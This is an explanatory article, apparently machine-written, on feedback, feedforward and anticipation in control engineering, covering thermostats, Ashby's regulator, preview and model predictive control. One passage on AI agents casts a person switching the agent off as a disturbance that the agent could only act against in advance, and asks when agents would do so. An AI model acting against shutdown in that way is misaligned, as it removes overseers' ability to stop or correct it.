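# Feedback, Feedforward and Anticipation: When AI Agents Act on Predicted Disturbances

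## What do feedback, feedforward and anticipation mean?

Feedback and feedforward are two ways of keeping a quantity near a target while outside influences push it away. A feedback controller measures how far the quantity has strayed and pushes it back. A feedforward controller measures or predicts the outside influence and acts against it before the quantity strays. Both terms are used in control engineering and in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of regulation in machines and animals. Anticipation is a looser term, used in biology, for behaviour that depends on a prediction of what comes later. All three ideas are relevant to AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions, because an agent may be able to predict some disturbances to its work, including a person about to stop it.

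### The heated room

A heated room with a thermostat illustrates most of the terms. The regulated variable is the room's temperature. The set point, or reference, is the target temperature chosen by someone in the house, say 20 °C. The thermostat is the controller, which switches the heater on and off. The error is the set point minus the measured temperature, so a reading of 19.5 °C gives an error of half a degree. A disturbance is anything other than the controller's own action that pushes the temperature off target, such as a frost, an open window or a dozen guests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, distinguishes disturbances from measurement noise, which affects the reading but not the room, and from model uncertainty, which is the difference between the controller's model of the room and the actual room.

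A thermostat works by feedback. *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* (Heylighen and Joslyn, 2001, Principia Cybernetica Web) describes a sensitive thermostat that may start the heater once the room has cooled a tenth of a degree below the target, and stops it when the room is warm again. The thermostat needs some error before it can act, because only the error indicates which way to act. This hardly matters in a room, because the temperature drifts slowly and the heater comes on while the deviation is still too small for anyone to notice.

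Now put a second thermometer outside the window and give the heater an adjustable output. Suppose the room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the street. The power needed to hold the set point is then

power = 100 × (set point − outdoor temperature),

which comes to 1,500 watts when it is 5 °C outside and 2,000 watts when it is freezing. A controller that reads the outdoor thermometer can work out the extra 500 watts from that reading alone and supply them while the room is still at 20 °C. This is feedforward control. It depends on a model of what cold outside does to the room inside, and here the model is the single number 100. A better one would include the time the cold takes to get through the wall, since a heater that responds at once will overheat the room for a while.

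A controller that relies only on an outdoor thermometer can't detect heat produced indoors. In Principia Cybernetica Web's example, someone lights the oven as the street cools, and the controller keeps heating a room that is already too warm. A feedback thermostat would detect the error whatever its cause. The same source also describes buffering, a passive remedy in which thick walls reduce temperature swings without a controller, though they cannot keep a room warmer than the average temperature outdoors.

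Engineers call the thermostat's arrangement a closed loop because the heater changes the temperature, and the temperature measured by the sensor changes what the heater does next. Without that return path, the loop is open. A heater on a timer runs in open loop, and so does one that follows only an outdoor thermometer, although it has better information than the timer. *Physical AI* treats open and closed loops as the ends of a design spectrum and describes capable robots as combining them, with feedforward motion running inside a slower feedback loop. Even a household thermostat, which is a feedback device, can include a small prediction. A heater stays hot for some time after it switches off, so a good thermostat cuts the power slightly before the room reaches 20 °C.

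### Ashby's scheme

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby reduced all such cases to four letters. As Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, sets it out, D is the source of disturbance and T is the environment through which the disturbance works. E stands for the essential variables, the ones that must stay within limits if an animal is to live or a factory to run. Without a regulator the influence runs in one direction:

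D → T → E

The regulator R, such as a brain or a thermostat, also acts on T. Its job is to keep E within the acceptable set of states whatever D does. Ashby's theory of regulation takes that set as already settled, for example that a cat must stay dry and a fish must stay wet.

In Ashby's view, a good regulator stops information about D from reaching E. He tests this by comparing the temperature records of two heated water baths after a day of similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose disturbances can't be inferred from its record. Similarly, if someone in an air-conditioned room can tell from its warmth that the day outside is getting hot, the air conditioner is a poor one.

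R, however, needs that information, and it can come by more than one route. On the direct route, R receives a signal from D itself and acts on T before the disturbance has done its work:

D → R → T

In Ashby's example, a mouse approached by a cat may reach its hole before the claws strike. The threat appears at D, R turns it into a response, and the threat and response then together determine the outcome at E. The mouse avoids disaster by responding to the threat.

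On the indirect route, R receives nothing until the disturbance has gone through the environment and shifted the essential variable:

D → T → E → R

The example here is a water bath that a thermostat should keep between 36 and 37 °C. When someone walks up and lowers a cold flask into the water, no sensor detects the person or the flask, so the heater stays off until the water begins to cool. The thermostat can't detect an open door or an approaching patch of sunlight either. Ashby finds the same arrangement in the body. People who live at high altitude develop more red blood cells, but the increase begins only when their tissues run short of oxygen, not when they decide to move up a mountain. In an intermediate case, R takes its reading from T, after the disturbance has entered the environment but before E has changed.

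Information about a disturbance reaches the regulator directly in feedforward and indirectly in feedback, which Ashby calls error-controlled regulation. Ashby proved that an error-controlled regulator can never be perfect. Many things in nature and commerce look like attempts to shorten the path from disturbance to regulator. Ashby's examples include the fatty sheath that speeds up nerve fibres, the sense of smell, which lets an animal prepare before it meets another body, and a cable telling a port that a ship with perishable cargo is coming.

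Besides their wiring, the mouse and the bath differ in whether an error can be corrected after it happens. If the bath is at 35.8 °C, the heater can still bring it back to the right temperature. Ashby lists states of the mouse that do not count as survival: in four separate pieces, without its head, or dissolved in the blood of the cat. Once the mouse is in any of these states, information from E comes too late to help.

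Ashby calls the mouse's escape anticipation, but nothing in the diagram requires the mouse to expect claws. An inherited reflex that sends it down the hole at the first smell of cat would fit the diagram just as well. The direct route shows where the information comes from, but not whether anything inside the mouse amounts to a prediction.

### How the terms arose

The technique of feedforward is older than its name, and in electronics it is also older than the better-known technique of negative feedback. According to IEEE Cincinnati's *Scanning the Past*, a lecture in March 1923 prompted the American telephone engineer Harold Black to devise a feedforward amplifier, which isolated its own distortion and cancelled it. It worked fairly well in the laboratory, but operators had to keep adjusting its currents and voltages, and it was too complicated to sell. Black did not think of the negative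 feedback amplifier until August 1927, when he sketched it on a blank page of *The New York Times*. *A Microwave Feed-Forward Experiment* (1971), a report on a later feedforward amplifier, dates Black's feedforward method to 1924, which is still several years before his feedback amplifier.

Prediction entered the theory during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the field's founding essay to this work. That essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), written with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, classifies behaviour in a series of divisions, based only on an object's inputs and outputs. It first sets aside passive behaviour, such as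 that of a thrown stone, whose energy comes entirely from outside. Active behaviour may be random or purposeful, and it is purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this test, but a clock does not, because its hands are not moving towards a final state.

The essay then divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback, which it defines as control by the remaining distance from the goal. A snake striking at a frog uses no feedback, because the strike is too fast for anything the snake sees after it starts to alter it. An amoeba following a source and a cat chasing a mouse both use feedback. The cat also predicts, since it runs towards the place where the mouse will be, but nobody has seen an amoeba extrapolate like this. The 1943 scheme therefore treats prediction as a subclass of feedback behaviour and ranks it by order.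 The cat needs first-order prediction, of the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. The senses limit prediction, so a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it can smell where the quarry went but gets no usable information about when. The nervous system also limits prediction, and the essay suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage the third or fourth order.

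De Florio (2014), in *Behavior, Organization, Substance*, uses more familiar words for this division, calling systems with feedback reactive and those that also extrapolate proactive. In De Florio's account, a proactive system has to store what it perceives, relate new data to old, build a model that predicts a future state, and use that prediction to steer its feedback loop. Ashby's direct route requires much less of a system.

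Rosenblueth and colleagues counted prediction as feedback in 1943, though later usage often pairs it with feedforward. They asked whether a system extrapolates, while Ashby asked where a regulator gets its information, and the answer to one question does not settle the other. The cat extrapolates and keeps correcting itself by sight. The heater with the outdoor thermometer uses information directly from the disturbance but involves almost no prediction, since it just multiplies the present temperature difference by 100. If the heater were connected to tomorrow's weather forecast, it would use both prediction and information about the disturbance. Engineers call what the forecast provides "preview", meaning information about a disturbance that reaches the controller before the disturbance takes effect.

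Logan (2015), in *Feedforward, I. A. Richards, Cybernetics and Marshall McLuhan*, credits the word "feedforward" to the literary critic I. A. Richards, who used it in 1951 in a talk on language at the eighth Macy Conference, one of a series of meetings where cyberneticians developed their ideas. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has no earlier example. Richards was thinking of conversation, in which a speaker has to guess what context the audience will lack and supply it before the message. Logan found an example in the talk itself. Reading the transcript six decades later, he was baffled by "taping", a term used in 1951 for feeding tape into a computer. Engineers soon adopted the word "feedforward". The same dictionary entry includes a 1963 quotation about "anticipatory (feed-forward) control", which solves equations to predict how a system's inputs will affect its outputs.

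The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen set out a theory of anticipation in his 1985 book *Anticipatory Systems*. An anticipatory system changes its present state according to what its internal model predicts for a later time.

### Agents, policies and world models

An AI agent is a program that observes, chooses an action, observes what happens next and chooses again. Examples include a program that plays a video game and a language model that works through a programming task by reading files and running commands. An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers.

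Developers often set those numbers through reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a scoring rule scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high scores more likely. This is also a feedback loop, but it is slower than the thermostat's. The thermostat's error changes what the heater does in the next minute, while a low reward changes the policy the agent follows in later attempts. An agent may therefore act before a disturbance because its policy was trained on thousands of earlier attempts in which the disturbance came before the agent responded.

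A world model is information inside an agent that is enough to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. An agent with a usable world model can compare actions by their likely results before taking any. But a policy could in principle be a long table that pairs each observation with an action, and an observer who watched only the actions might have trouble telling such a table from an agent that predicts results.

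A "feedforward neural network" is named for its wiring, in which signals pass from the input through successive layers to the output and never loop back. The name has nothing to do with feedforward control. If such a network takes the thermostat's error as its input and its output switches the heater, it is an ordinary feedback controller.

In Ashby's notation, R is an AI agent's policy, T is the agent's surroundings, and E is whatever its training or instructions lead it to keep within bounds, such as steady progress on a task. D might be a server that fails or a file that another program overwrites, and the agent can usually notice and repair the damage. D might also be a person who overrides the agent or switches it off. The agent can't correct anything after a shutdown, so within a single run it is more like the mouse than the water bath, and it could only act against the shutdown beforehand.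 Under what conditions does an agent act against a disturbance, including a person's intervention, before it happens?

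## What can feedforward do that feedback cannot, and what does it cost?

Feedforward can, in principle, cancel a disturbance completely, which feedback can't do because it needs an error to respond to. But feedforward depends on a sensor for the disturbance and a model of its effect, and if either is wrong, nothing in the feedforward path will correct the mistake.

### Ashby's argument

Ashby treats regulation as a table. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response by the regulator R, and each cell holds the resulting outcome for E, the essential variable. He assumes that the outcomes within any one column all differ, so if R always gave the same response, each disturbance would produce a different outcome. A regulator that detects the disturbance directly can choose a different column for each row. If the same outcome appears in every row, R can produce it whatever the disturbance,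 and regulation is perfect.

An error-controlled regulator doesn't have this freedom, because its response must be a fixed function of the outcome. Suppose two different disturbances led to the same outcome. R would respond the same way to both, so both cells would be in the same column. But no column contains the same outcome twice. Different disturbances must therefore lead to different outcomes, so E takes as many values as D. Ashby concludes that such a regulator achieves no regulation at all, whatever rule it uses to turn outcomes into responses.

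He also gives a less formal version. R gets its information about D only through the environment and E. The better R holds E steady, the less information E carries about D, and if E never changed, it would carry none. For example, a thermostat that held a water bath at exactly 36.5 °C all day would have no signal to act on.

The proof counts distinct outcomes and ignores how far apart they are, which is why its result looks too strong given that thermostats work. Suppose two disturbances would have shifted the bath's temperature by 5 and 10 degrees, and feedback reduces the shifts to 0.05 and 0.1 degrees. Ashby's count stays the same because the outcomes are still distinct, but the remaining shifts are too small to matter to anyone using the bath.

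Ashby's own reply is similar. The states of E often lie along a scale of undesirability instead of dividing into good and fatal. A land animal passes through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and if it turns back halfway, it survives with some discomfort. R can use the information from small errors to prevent large ones. For Ashby, this is the basic theory of the simple feedback regulator.

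Feedback can use small errors to prevent large ones only if small errors occur. When states divide sharply into normal and lethal, as they do for Ashby's mouse, the first information the regulator can get from the essential variables is that the animal is dead. A shutdown is just as final for an AI agent within a single run, but the training algorithm can still adjust the policy for later runs.

### The same limit in algebra

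Engineers reach a similar conclusion with a short calculation. Let y be the deviation of the regulated variable from its set point, u the controller's action and d the disturbance. Then

y = G u + Gd d

where G is the effect of the controller's action on y, and Gd is the effect of the disturbance on y. Once the system has settled, G and Gd are ordinary numbers. While it is still changing, they are what engineers call transfer functions, which also describe how quickly each effect arrives. For linear systems the algebra is the same either way.

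A simple feedback controller acts in proportion to the error, so u = −K y, where K is the controller's gain. Substituting this gives y = −G K y + Gd d, and collecting the terms in y gives

y = Gd d / (1 + G K).

Feedback therefore divides the deviation by 1 + GK. A larger K makes the deviation smaller, but no finite K eliminates it. K also cannot be increased without limit, because every real loop has some lag. A strong correction that takes effect late pushes the variable past its target, the next correction pushes it back harder, and the swings grow.

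A feedforward controller uses d instead of y. If it sets

u = −(Gd / G) d

then G u equals −Gd d, the two effects cancel and y is zero. But the cancellation is exact only if the model is right, the controller measures the disturbance in time, and an engineer can build a device that computes Gd/G.

*Feedforward Design*, a chapter from a control engineering textbook, notes that feedforward works by making the difference between two terms small, while feedback multiplies the disturbance by a small number. This makes feedforward more sensitive to mistakes. If GK is 10, feedback leaves one eleventh of the deviation. If the heater is 10% stronger than expected, GK becomes 11 and feedback leaves one twelfth. With feedforward, the same 10% difference leaves an error one tenth the size of the disturbance.

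### A room with an open window

Let x be a room's deviation from its set point in degrees, measured every ten minutes, and suppose that

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) + d.

Left alone, the room loses a fifth of any deviation in each step. Suppose someone opens a window, which takes away 2 degrees per step, so d = −2. Without control, x stops changing when x = 0.8x − 2, so 0.2x = −2 and x = −10. A room set to 20 °C ends up at 10 °C.

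With feedback of u = −0.5x alone, the room settles where x = 0.3x − 2, at −2/0.7, or about −2.86 degrees. Exact feedforward would set u = 2 and leave no deviation. If the feedforward is 20% too weak, it sets u = 1.6, which leaves −0.4 of the disturbance uncancelled, and the room settles at −0.4/0.2, or −2 degrees. With both controllers running, the feedback acts only on that −0.4, and the room settles at −0.4/0.7, or about −0.57 degrees.

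| Controller | Deviation after one step | Deviation once settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −10 |
| Feedback | −2 | −2.86 |
| Feedforward, 20% too weak | −0.4 | −2 |
| Feedback and weak feedforward | −0.4 | −0.57 |
| Exact feedforward | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback with integral action | −2 | 0 |
| Weak feedforward, feedback and integral action | −0.4 | 0 |

Feedback does nothing in the first step, whatever the value of K, because the room was on target when the window opened, so the error and the correction were both zero. A larger K reduces the settled deviation, but the deviation is more than 1 degree at every K below 1.8, and from 1.8 upward the room never settles.

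### Integral action

Most industrial feedback controllers avoid a permanent deviation by adding up past errors and acting on the total as well as on the present error. Engineers call this integral action. In the room, the controller might set

u = −0.5 x − 0.1 S

where S is the sum of all deviations so far. If x stayed at any constant value other than zero, S would keep growing, u would keep growing with it, and the room would keep changing. So the room can settle only at x = 0. By then S has reached −20, and the integral term supplies exactly the 2 degrees per step that the window takes away.

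The deviation is −2 after one step and −2.4 after two, then shrinks to about −0.76 after ten steps and −0.14 after twenty. The occupants endure a total of 20 degree-steps of cold before the integral term's sum is large enough to cancel the disturbance. A stronger integral term would reduce that total, at the risk of making the temperature oscillate, but it would not prevent the 2-degree drop in the first step.

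Integral action may seem to contradict Ashby, because E ends at the same value whatever the constant disturbance was. But Ashby's regulator responds only to the present outcome, and this one has a memory. The information about the window still came through E, as the errors that built up S. The memory also helps only as long as it stays accurate. It suits a steady draught, but if gusts keep changing the heat loss, S is always somewhat out of date. (Control theorists describe S as a simple model of a constant disturbance, an idea that the internal model principle generalises.)

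The advantage of integral action is clearest when the controller's model is wrong. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, Skogestad (2023) designed a feedforward controller and a feedback controller with integral action to respond identically to a change of set point, then made the simulated process 50% more responsive than the model. The feedforward controller overshot the new set point by 50% and stayed there. The feedback controller reached it somewhat sooner than planned and ended with no error. It still worked well with a delay added to the measurement, although feedback, unlike feedforward, can become unstable if the delay is long enough.

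### Timing

Feedforward prevents an error only if its correction takes effect no later than the disturbance. Suppose the room has a sensor on the window, but the signal reaches the heater one step late. After one step, the room is 2 degrees too cold, just as it was with feedback. The exact correction then stops any further cooling, and the deviation shrinks from −2 to −1.6 degrees, then to −1.28, and so on.

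The algebra leads to the same requirement, because computing Gd/G means inverting the effect of the controller's action and, as *Feedforward Design* explains, the inverse of a delay is a prediction. If the heater takes five minutes to warm the room, the controller needs information about a disturbance five minutes before it affects the room. If the disturbance takes at least five minutes to get through the wall, the controller can respond in time. Otherwise it needs preview.

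Some processes also respond in the wrong direction at first. Their exact inverse is unstable, so the calculated control action would grow without limit, and engineers use an approximate inverse instead, often just a constant. If a disturbance affects the regulated variable at the same moment the sensor detects it, feedforward has no advantage over feedback.

Delay also gives feedforward its advantage. *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty* (Faanes and Skogestad, 2003) cites a result by Morari and Zafiriou that, with a perfect model, the best possible feedforward controller can outperform the best possible feedback controller only if the process has a feature such as a delay or an initial response in the wrong direction. Without such features, feedback can in theory react so fast and so strongly that the error never becomes noticeable. In the room, the one-step lag between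 measurement and effect is enough to give feedforward the advantage.

### Disturbances without a sensor

The room with the window sensor has the same weakness as the earlier one with only an outdoor thermometer, and here we can calculate the resulting error. Suppose a radiator fails while the window is open, cooling the room by another degree per step. Exact feedforward for the window doesn't compensate for the radiator failure, and the room settles 5 degrees too cold. Adding feedback of −0.5x reduces this error to 1.43 degrees without any information about the radiator.

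Detecting a disturbance may not be enough, because the right response usually also depends on the present state of the environment. A regulator with poor information about that state will respond badly even to a disturbance it has detected. Ashby gives the example of a railway signalman in fog, who knows that the fog has come but can't tell where the trains are.

### Errors in the model

Faanes and Skogestad show that with ideal feedforward, the fraction of a disturbance's effect that remains equals the relative error in the model. In the room example, a 20% error left 2 degrees of the original 10-degree drop. If a disturbance would push a quantity 100 times further than users can tolerate, feedforward alone needs a model accurate to within 1%. Few models are that accurate, so engineers also need feedback to handle large disturbances.

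Feedforward can also do harm. Skogestad gives a short proof of when this happens. Suppose the controller's action is really a times as strong as in the model, and the disturbance is b times as strong. The fraction of the disturbance's effect that remains is then

1 − a/b.

If a is 2 and b is 1, the fraction is −1, so the deviation is as large as it would have been with no control, but in the opposite direction. If a is 2.5, the deviation is 50% larger than with no control. Smaller errors can have the same effect if they go in opposite directions. When the action is a third stronger than modelled and the disturbance a third weaker, the ratio of a to b is again 2, and feedforward doesn't reduce the size of the deviation. Faanes and Skogestad think that errors large enough to make feedforward harmful may quite easily occur in practice.

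Engineers therefore sometimes deliberately weaken the feedforward by multiplying the calculated action by what Skogestad calls a "chicken factor", typically 0.8. The 20% shortfall in the room could have been such a choice. A factor of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the disturbance uncancelled when the model is right, but a/b can rise to 2.5 instead of 2 before feedforward becomes worse than no feedforward.

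The effect of a timing error depends on how quickly the disturbance changes. If it changes slowly, a correction that is slightly early or late works almost as well as one on time. If the disturbance oscillates, feedforward begins to do harm when the period falls below six times the timing error. When the period is twice the timing error, the correction arrives just as the disturbance has reversed, so it adds to the disturbance and doubles the deviation.

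Faanes and Skogestad simulated feedforward control with two water tanks. Hot water flows through one tank into the other, where it mixes with cold water, and the controller adjusts the cold flow according to the temperature of the incoming hot water. When the controller's model had the wrong delay, feedforward reduced slow swings in the outlet temperature, made no difference to faster ones and enlarged the fastest. Filtering out rapid changes in the feedforward signal reduced the harm a little, but it made the controller perform worse on the slower swings, and worse overall when the model was right.

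Feedforward has an advantage in stability because its action doesn't depend on the regulated variable. A bad model can produce large errors, but not the growing oscillations of a badly tuned feedback loop. *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes an exception in equipment that cancels noise or vibration. The actuator's output can travel back to the sensor that measures the disturbance, creating a feedback loop that the designer has to make stable. Engineers still use feedforward in this equipment because feedback has its own limit, called the Bode integral. Roughly, feedback that suppresses a disturbance at some frequencies must amplify it at others, and when noise covers a wide band, there are few frequencies where amplification is harmless.

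### Why engineers combine them

In the room, feedback alone leaves about 29% of the deviation and weak feedforward alone leaves 20%. Together they leave 29% of 20%, or 5.7%, so the room settles at a deviation of −0.57 degrees. The fractions multiply like this for any linear system with the two controllers side by side. Feedforward removes most of the disturbance before it causes an error, and feedback reduces what is left, including the effects of a wrong model and of disturbances that no sensor detects. Adding integral action eventually removes the last 0.57 degrees, and the deviation never exceeds half a degree in the meantime.

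Combining the two also allows a slower feedback loop, if feedforward removes most of the disturbance first. A loop that has to correct the full disturbance must be fast and strong, which brings it closer to instability.

A steam boiler is a standard example. The water in its drum must not fall so low that the pipes overheat, or rise so high that water gets into the turbine. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure drops, extra bubbles form, and the water level rises at first even though the boiler is losing water. A controller that relied on the level alone would wrongly start by cutting the water supply. *Feedforward Design* describes a controller that compares the steam flowing out with the water flowing in and quickly adjusts the water to match, while feedback from the level corrects any remaining error.

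Feedback and feedforward together are sometimes not enough. When Faanes and Skogestad gave the feedback loop in their two-tank process a long delay, adding feedforward helped, but swings of intermediate speed still went beyond the permitted range. Engineers then need to change the process itself, for example by adding a buffer tank, which reduces swings passively, as thick walls do in a house. Skogestad adds that engineers may need to design the two controllers together so that they don't work against each other.

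### Model predictive control

In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to calculate the series of future actions with the best predicted result. It carries out only the first action, measures what happened, and calculates a new series. Each series is an open-loop plan, like feedforward. But every plan starts from a new measurement, so the controller as a whole also works by feedback.

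A very short-sighted version fits the room. The controller predicts the next deviation as 0.8x + u + (its estimate of d) and chooses the u that makes this zero:

u = −0.8 x − (estimate of d).

The term in x is feedback. The name for the other term depends on where the estimate comes from. If a sensor on the window supplies it, the term is feedforward and the room never gets cold. Without a sensor, the controller can start with an estimate of zero and correct it by comparing each prediction with the result. It predicts no deviation for the first step, measures −2, and adds the difference to its estimate. If the rest of the model is right, the room is back on target one step later. The formula is the same in both cases, but the information reaches the controller by Ashby's direct route in the first and by his indirect route in the second.

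If the room's controller never updated its estimate, the room would stay 2 degrees too cold indefinitely, and every prediction of a full recovery would be wrong. Skogestad warns that model predictive control doesn't include integral action automatically, so engineers have to build it in. The original industrial versions did so by adding the difference between the measured and predicted outputs to later predictions, much as the room's controller does.

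A controller that plans ahead can take exactly the same actions as one that only reacts to the present state. When the system is linear, the actions have no limits and the cost function is a sum of squares, the first action of the best plan is always a fixed multiple of that state. An engineer can therefore calculate the multiplier once and use an ordinary proportional feedback controller instead of recalculating the whole plan at every step.

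A controller relies on feedforward for longer when it replans less often. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) describes systems that carry out several planned actions before measuring again, because measuring and calculating use resources. Such a system runs on feedforward alone between measurements, and each new measurement and recalculation acts as a feedback correction.

A predictive controller also does not necessarily predict its disturbances. *ModelPredictiveControl.jl* (2024), which presents a software package for building such controllers, simulates a tank fed partly by a separate hot-water pipe whose flow suddenly drops. A controller that measures this flow keeps the tank within its limits. Unless the user supplies a forecast, however, the software assumes that a measured disturbance will stay at its present value, so the controller predicts how the current flow will affect the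 tank but not how the flow will change.

All this requires a model of every variable the controller uses, and such models are expensive to build and maintain. Skogestad argues that simpler combinations of feedback and feedforward are often better. He cites a 1996 comparison by Ricker on a standard simulated chemical plant, in which a set of separate feedback controllers did better than nonlinear model predictive control. But he recommends model predictive control when information about future disturbances, set points or prices is available.

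## When is it worth acting on a predicted disturbance?

It is worth acting on a predicted disturbance if the warning leaves enough time to act, the prediction is reliable enough, and the expected harm outweighs the drawbacks of acting. The case for acting is strongest when later repair is impossible or difficult, because prevention avoids less harm when the damage is easy to repair. Control theorists have calculated how much warning and accuracy help in simple systems, and experiments with a steering wheel have measured how much warning helps people.

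### Warning and reaction time

In table tennis, feedback arrives almost too late to use. According to *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*, top players take less than 200 milliseconds from accelerating the racket to hitting the ball, and people need about 160 milliseconds to move an arm in response to something they see. A player who notices an error as the stroke begins has less than 40 milliseconds left to correct it, so the stroke depends mostly on a prediction of where the ball will be.

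*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies a task that needs both prediction and feedback. The player uses a motorized gaming wheel to steer a virtual mountain bike down a trail. The player can see bends in the trail in advance, but can detect a bump only when the motor twists the wheel.

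Their basic model of the rider is

x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t) + u(t)

where x is the distance from the trail, w is a disturbance of at most one unit per step, and u is the steering. In the supplement to *Diversity enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, they calculate the smallest worst-case error that any rider could guarantee:

max(0, reaction time − warning) + 1/(2^R − 1)

The reaction time and the warning time are both in steps, and R is the number of bits per step that the rider's nervous system can carry from the senses to the muscles. The first part of the error comes from delay. If the rider reacts three steps late, a disturbance can push the bike three units off the trail before any correction takes effect. Once the warning is as long as the reaction time, this part is zero and more warning doesn't help. The second part comes from coarse steering. With one bit per step, the rider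 has only two commands to choose from and this part can reach one unit, but with five bits it is at most 1/31 of a unit.

*WheelCon* (Liu, Nakahira and colleagues, 2018) describes the game and a trial of it with one person. At first, the player could see the trail one second ahead. The game shortened this warning every 30 seconds, until the player saw the trail only half a second after the bike had passed it. The player's error hardly changed until the warning fell to 0.3 seconds, and then it rose roughly linearly. The formula predicts this pattern for someone with a reaction time of about 0.3 seconds. The error also rose linearly with delays of up to 0.75 seconds in the wheel's effect.

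Nakahira and colleagues tested four people, with conditions ranging from 0.8 seconds of warning to 0.4 seconds of delay. The players also steered along a straight trail with bumps lasting half a second, a winding trail without bumps, and a winding trail with bumps. The error on the last trail was roughly the sum of the errors on the other two, so following the trail and correcting for bumps seem to have interfered little with each other. Steering lagged behind bumps by about 367 milliseconds and behind changes in the trail by about 1,000 milliseconds, and both lags stayed about the same when the players handled bends and bumps together. The longer lag is consistent with players seeing a bend one second ahead, as in Liu and colleagues' version of this test, and turning when it arrives, so it need not mean slow reactions.

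### How far ahead to predict

Extra warning is useless in the bike model because the model puts no penalty on steering. If strong actions are heavily penalised, a controller can benefit from starting early and spreading out the effort. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) calculates this benefit for linear-quadratic control, in which the system is linear and the controller tries to minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions. At each step, the controller receives the exact values of the next k disturbances.

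The benefit of one more prediction provably shrinks exponentially as the number of predictions grows, whether the disturbances are random or an adversary picks them to do the most damage. The rate depends on how quickly feedback removes errors. Let F be the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step under the best feedback. In a system with one variable and independent random disturbances, each further prediction is worth F² times as much as the one before. A distant disturbance has little bearing on the present action, because feedback will have removed most of the action's effect by the time the disturbance arrives.

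Take the room from the open-window example again, x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) + d(t), but let d vary at random around zero with a variance of 1, and give squared deviations and squared heating equal weight. The best feedback leaves about 34% of a deviation after one step, so F² is about 0.11. Yu and colleagues' formula then gives these costs:

| Disturbances known in advance | Average cost per step |
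|---|---|
| None | 1.370 |
| 1 | 0.578 |
| 2 | 0.488 |
| 3 | 0.478 |
| All | 0.476 |

The first prediction provides 89% of the benefit of knowing the whole future. If heating is 100 times as expensive, the controller has to act gently over many steps. F rises to 0.78, each prediction is worth 61% as much as the one before, and the first provides 39% of the benefit.

Yu and colleagues also measure regret, which is how much worse a controller performs than one that knows every disturbance from the start. To keep total regret below a fixed limit over T steps, the number of predictions only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of T. The room with equal weights needs about three predictions for a run of 1,000 steps and six for a million. Ordinary model predictive control achieves this, and Yu and colleagues proved that for some systems no controller can do so with a slower-growing number.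 A single prediction is sometimes enough, for example when a coin toss decides at the start whether every disturbance will be +1 or −1, because the first disturbance then reveals all the others.

*On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2021) derives a limit on regret for model predictive control when the costs also change over time. It shows that regret is a quadratic function of the differences between the controller's actions and the best actions in hindsight, so small differences add very little regret, and halving all of them cuts it to a quarter.

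### Preview and the limits of feedback

Bode's integral, the limit on feedback from the last section, applies to S, the size of the error divided by the size of the disturbance at a given frequency. For a process that is stable without control, the average of log₂ S over all frequencies can't be below zero. So if feedback halves the effect of the disturbance over half the frequency range, it must on average double it over the other half.

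Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, worked out how far preview relaxes this limit. In their model, a disturbance takes time to reach the process, and meanwhile a separate channel sends the controller information about it. The channel can carry C bits per step. If the disturbance is normally distributed, then

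average of log₂ S ≥ U − C

where U is zero for a stable process. For an unstable process, U is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the factors by which its unstable parts grow in each step. One bit of preview per step could thus allow the controller to halve a disturbance at every frequency, and two bits could allow it to cut the disturbance to a quarter. If a deviation doubles at every step without control, U is 1, so the first bit only makes up for the instability.

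The limit applies to any controller that doesn't use information from the future, including nonlinear ones, and doesn't depend on how early the preview arrives. Martins and colleagues give an example that reaches the limit exactly, in which a noisy channel carries the preview and the controller subtracts its best estimate of the disturbance. A channel with no capacity leaves Bode's limit unchanged, and one with unlimited capacity lets the controller cancel the disturbance completely.

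### Unreliable predictions

*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) considers a controller that receives a list of predicted disturbances at the start, any of which may be wrong. In that case the controller has to decide which predictions to use. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information*, give a rule for systems with one variable, where predictions get less accurate the further ahead they look. The controller should use a prediction only if its relative error is below

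(1 − |F|) / (1 + |F|).

In the room with equal weights, the largest relative error at which a prediction is worth using is about 50%. With expensive heating it is only 12%, so the room that benefits most from distant predictions also needs them to be much more accurate. Yu and colleagues derived the rule by minimising an upper limit on the cost, and they leave open whether that limit is tight, so 50% and 12% are cautious guides rather than exact break-even points. A relative error above 100% is certainly too large, because a controller that assumes no disturbance has an error of exactly 100%. In one simulation, the possible error grew with the square of the distance, from 20% one step ahead to 80% at two steps and 180% at three. Using only the first few predictions worked better than using more.

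The same analysis shows that an exact prediction cancels one step of delay in the feedback. In a system whose deviations grow without control, the limit on the cost rises exponentially with the delay. For example, if a deviation doubles at each step, the limit eventually quadruples with each further step of delay. In a system like the room, where deviations fade without control, the limit stays below a fixed value however long the delay.

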